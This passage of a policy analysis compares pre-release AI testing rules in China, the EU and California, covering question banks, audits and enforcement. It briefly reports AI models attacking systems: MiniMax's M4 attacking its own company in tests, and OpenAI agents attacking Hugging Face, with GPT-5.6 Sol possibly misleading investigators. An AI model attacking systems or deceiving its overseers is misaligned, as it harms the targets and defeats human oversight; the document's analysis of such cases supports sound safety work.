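| Questions that may draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | Monthly | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | Weekly | None | None |

The 90% pass rate is a requirement in the main text, but the other figures come from an appendix marked "for reference", so they carry less weight. The appendix also doesn't specify how many questions a developer must replace each month.

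An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover matters such as copyright, privacy, defamation and unreliable answers in medicine or finance. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every political question.

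This test measures a model's safeguards and behaviour, not its capability. A model that could write attack code but refused to would pass, and none of the 31 risks is the ability to break into a network or help someone make a weapon.

In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) presents recent restrictions by MiniMax and DeepSeek as the companies' own measures, not as results of the filing tests. Ma reports that in MiniMax's own tests, its new model M4 broke published cryptographic schemes and combined software flaws to attack the company's systems. MiniMax restricted some of the model's capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to certain Chinese research institutions. At about the same time, DeepSeek announced stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models.

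The developer's question bank is also a weak held-out test because the developer writes the questions and may have tuned the model on them. The standard suggests tuning a model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, and its rules for the assessment bank do not require developers to keep that bank separate from the tuning questions. The authorities' own tests are harder to prepare for because the government has not published their contents, but outsiders cannot tell how often those questions change or whether they are any good.

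Unlike the US order, the standard requires developers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, says it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so quickly.

### What the EU requires

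The EU's AI Act sets special duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

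A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It therefore covers the dangerous capabilities missing from China's standard.

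Signatories have to test for these risks before release and try to elicit at least as much from a model as a relevant attacker could. They also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or unless they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could apply often, because few groups can test these models and developers have allowed them little time.

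The signatory then judges whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it set itself. If they are not, it must reduce them before releasing the model. By the time of release, it has to give the AI Office a report on its tests and reasoning, including at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one and the AI Office accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the signatory itself decides whether the model can be released under the code.

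How much this gate restricts a developer depends on how precise its criteria are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and a regulator can hardly show that a company broke a policy that leaves the decision open. The researchers note that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and the policies could have improved since.

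Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model through the developer's interface or source code, and test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it disagrees with a developer, it can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

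A scientific panel can also prompt an investigation. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the EU set up the panel in June with 60 independent experts, with no more than three from any one country. If the panel finds that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue a "qualified alert", which lets the Commission use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents. The EU can use these powers to stop a dangerous model, but usually after people have started using it.

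### California's SB 53

California's legislature approved a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for where people would use the model.

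SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a yearly safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify, assess and reduce major risks (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The framework must extend to models that the company uses only internally.

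When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as such a failure.

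SB 53 gives no official the power to approve or block a release. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by letting companies design their own precautions, making them disclose the details and giving public bodies a chance to check them. The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

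The law is stronger on disclosure than on checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without mandatory outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases. A company could truthfully report that its model failed every biology test, and the published summary might omit that the model was allowed very few tokens. Singer and colleagues partly agree, since they want California to strengthen the groups that evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

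### Accrediting outside auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on who may check AI systems. The first, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The second, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered auditors from audits covered by the law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

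Under SB 813, an approved organisation may charge market rates to the developer it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The organisation must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. The agency must create procedures for suspending organisations over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rule could help protect hidden questions, because an organisation that let them leak might lose its status.

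SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire an auditor as a condition of offering a model in California, so some news reports overstated it by describing it as a law on testing models before release. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check that a model met minimum safety requirements, but in the final version an audit covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without testing the model.

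The legislature also removed a major commercial incentive to take part. In an early draft, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. This change also prevents a developer from relying on a lenient auditor for legal protection. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the system voluntary.

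Illinois has gone further, with a law signed in July that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These audits can show whether a company keeps its promises, but they are too infrequent to serve as pre-release tests because a developer may release several models between audits.

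California may soon make outside testing compulsory. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to act quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The announcement does not explain what would happen to a model that failed an outside test without causing an emergency, so it is unclear whether failing would block a model's release.

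Accreditation alone would not make good audits affordable. TNW reports that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. An accredited auditor would face the same problems unless someone else paid for the computing and supplied a different model.

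### How the three systems compare

| | China | European Union | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | The developer; the authorities or their contractors also run tests | The developer, with outside evaluators in many cases | The developer |
| Who sees it? | Officials see the developer's questions; the official tests are secret | The AI Office receives results and samples | The public receives a summary |
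| How often does it change? | At least monthly for the developer's questions; unknown for the official tests | No fixed schedule, but methods must be up to date | No requirement |
| What does a failure trigger? | Officials withhold acceptance, and the developer can try again | The developer must reduce the risk before release; the Commission can intervene | Only what the developer's own framework promises |

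China has the strongest control over release and the most explicit rule for changing test questions, but the dangers it tests for are the least similar to those that concern AISI or METR. The EU has the most relevant tests but leaves the first decision to developers. California produces the most public information about risk assessments but has the least official control over how developers test.

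### The case for mandatory approval

Approval before release makes the most sense when nobody can undo the release. After a developer publishes a model's weights, a fine or recall cannot remove copies people have already downloaded. The British and American institutes that assessed Kimi K3 had no power to delay the release of its weights. Even with a closed model, an attacker may need only a few days of access to cause harm. Carvao (2026) argues in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the public gains nothing when people discover a model's dangerous hacking ability only after launch.

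A legal requirement would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test. If the law specified which version a developer had to provide, the developer could not withdraw access after an unwelcome report or offer a weaker checkpoint. Competitors would face the same delay, so a cautious company would lose less by waiting. OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. This is some evidence that leading developers can accept compulsory rules, though large companies can bear the costs more easily than small rivals.

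### Delay and weak measurement

Critics worry most about delay. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepts government reviews if they take "a few days or a few weeks". A few days is enough for AISI's automated tests but not for checking the results, so a regulator with that deadline would mostly be approving models based on automated scores.

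Those scores are not yet good enough to decide every case. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers submit 100 models, of which ten are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would hold back eight dangerous models and nine safe ones, and approve the other two dangerous ones. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, more than 90% of the models it held back would be safe. Nobody knows the real error rates for tests of rare, catastrophic abilities.

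Allowing retries makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. If the model has a 20% chance of passing each time, and its developer can submit it five times, the chance that it passes at least once is 67%. China's procedure allows repeated attempts, and the changes made between attempts may remove the fault or only teach the model to pass. A regulator would need fresh questions for each attempt and a record of every failure.

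A pass could also give the public false confidence that a model is safe. California tried to prevent this in SB 813 by requiring the agency to state that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model. A regulator that formally approves releases could hardly make the same disclaimer.

These problems are a stronger argument against a fixed pass mark than against a legal duty to test. A regulator could require outside testing, and require developers to delay release if the results are worrying, while also considering evidence beyond the score. This would take skilled judgement and give officials more discretion, which they could misuse.

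Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, objects that such laws become outdated almost immediately. That is a good reason to keep specific tests and thresholds out of statutes. A law can instead require an agency to update them, as SB 813 does with its criteria for auditors.

### Capture and political control

Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for developers or may do so later. The organisations that drafted China's standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax, whose services have to meet it. California's working groups on auditing must include engineers from competing AI companies. One writer who worked on *Trust but Verify* has moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These cases show how small the pool of experts is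 and why a regulator would need limits on staff moving between it and developers, though they are not evidence that anyone weakened a rule.

Political interference could be a greater danger than industry influence. China's pre-release test screens for answers the government dislikes as well as fraud and incitement to violence, and companies can't check the secret part for bias. Carvao concludes that pre-release reviews are risky without clear standards, deadlines, a right of appeal and protection from political pressure. A review limited to a few named capabilities, such as building biological weapons, would be harder to misuse politically than a general power to refuse "unsafe" models.

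### Models from outside the jurisdiction

A developer may avoid a pre-release testing requirement by launching elsewhere. Bit Wise suggested that Chinese companies might release products abroad first while waiting for approval at home, or concentrate on business customers, for whom the requirements were lighter. A company could also keep its best model out of the EU. Complying with different rules in each place costs more, which is why the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's auditing laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments still disagree on basic definitions and on which models to cover.

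China is now trying to control models that leave the country. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes the registration as state approval, citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The proposed controls would cover transferring a model or running it on foreign servers, but not using it from abroad through a website or app.

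Other governments have less control over foreign models. The EU can fine a company that sells there or order it to withdraw a model, and most large developers want European customers, so the EU has influence over commercial services wherever the company is based. It has much less influence over a developer that publishes weights and has no business in Europe. Even if California gained the power to approve models, people there could still run models downloaded from abroad.
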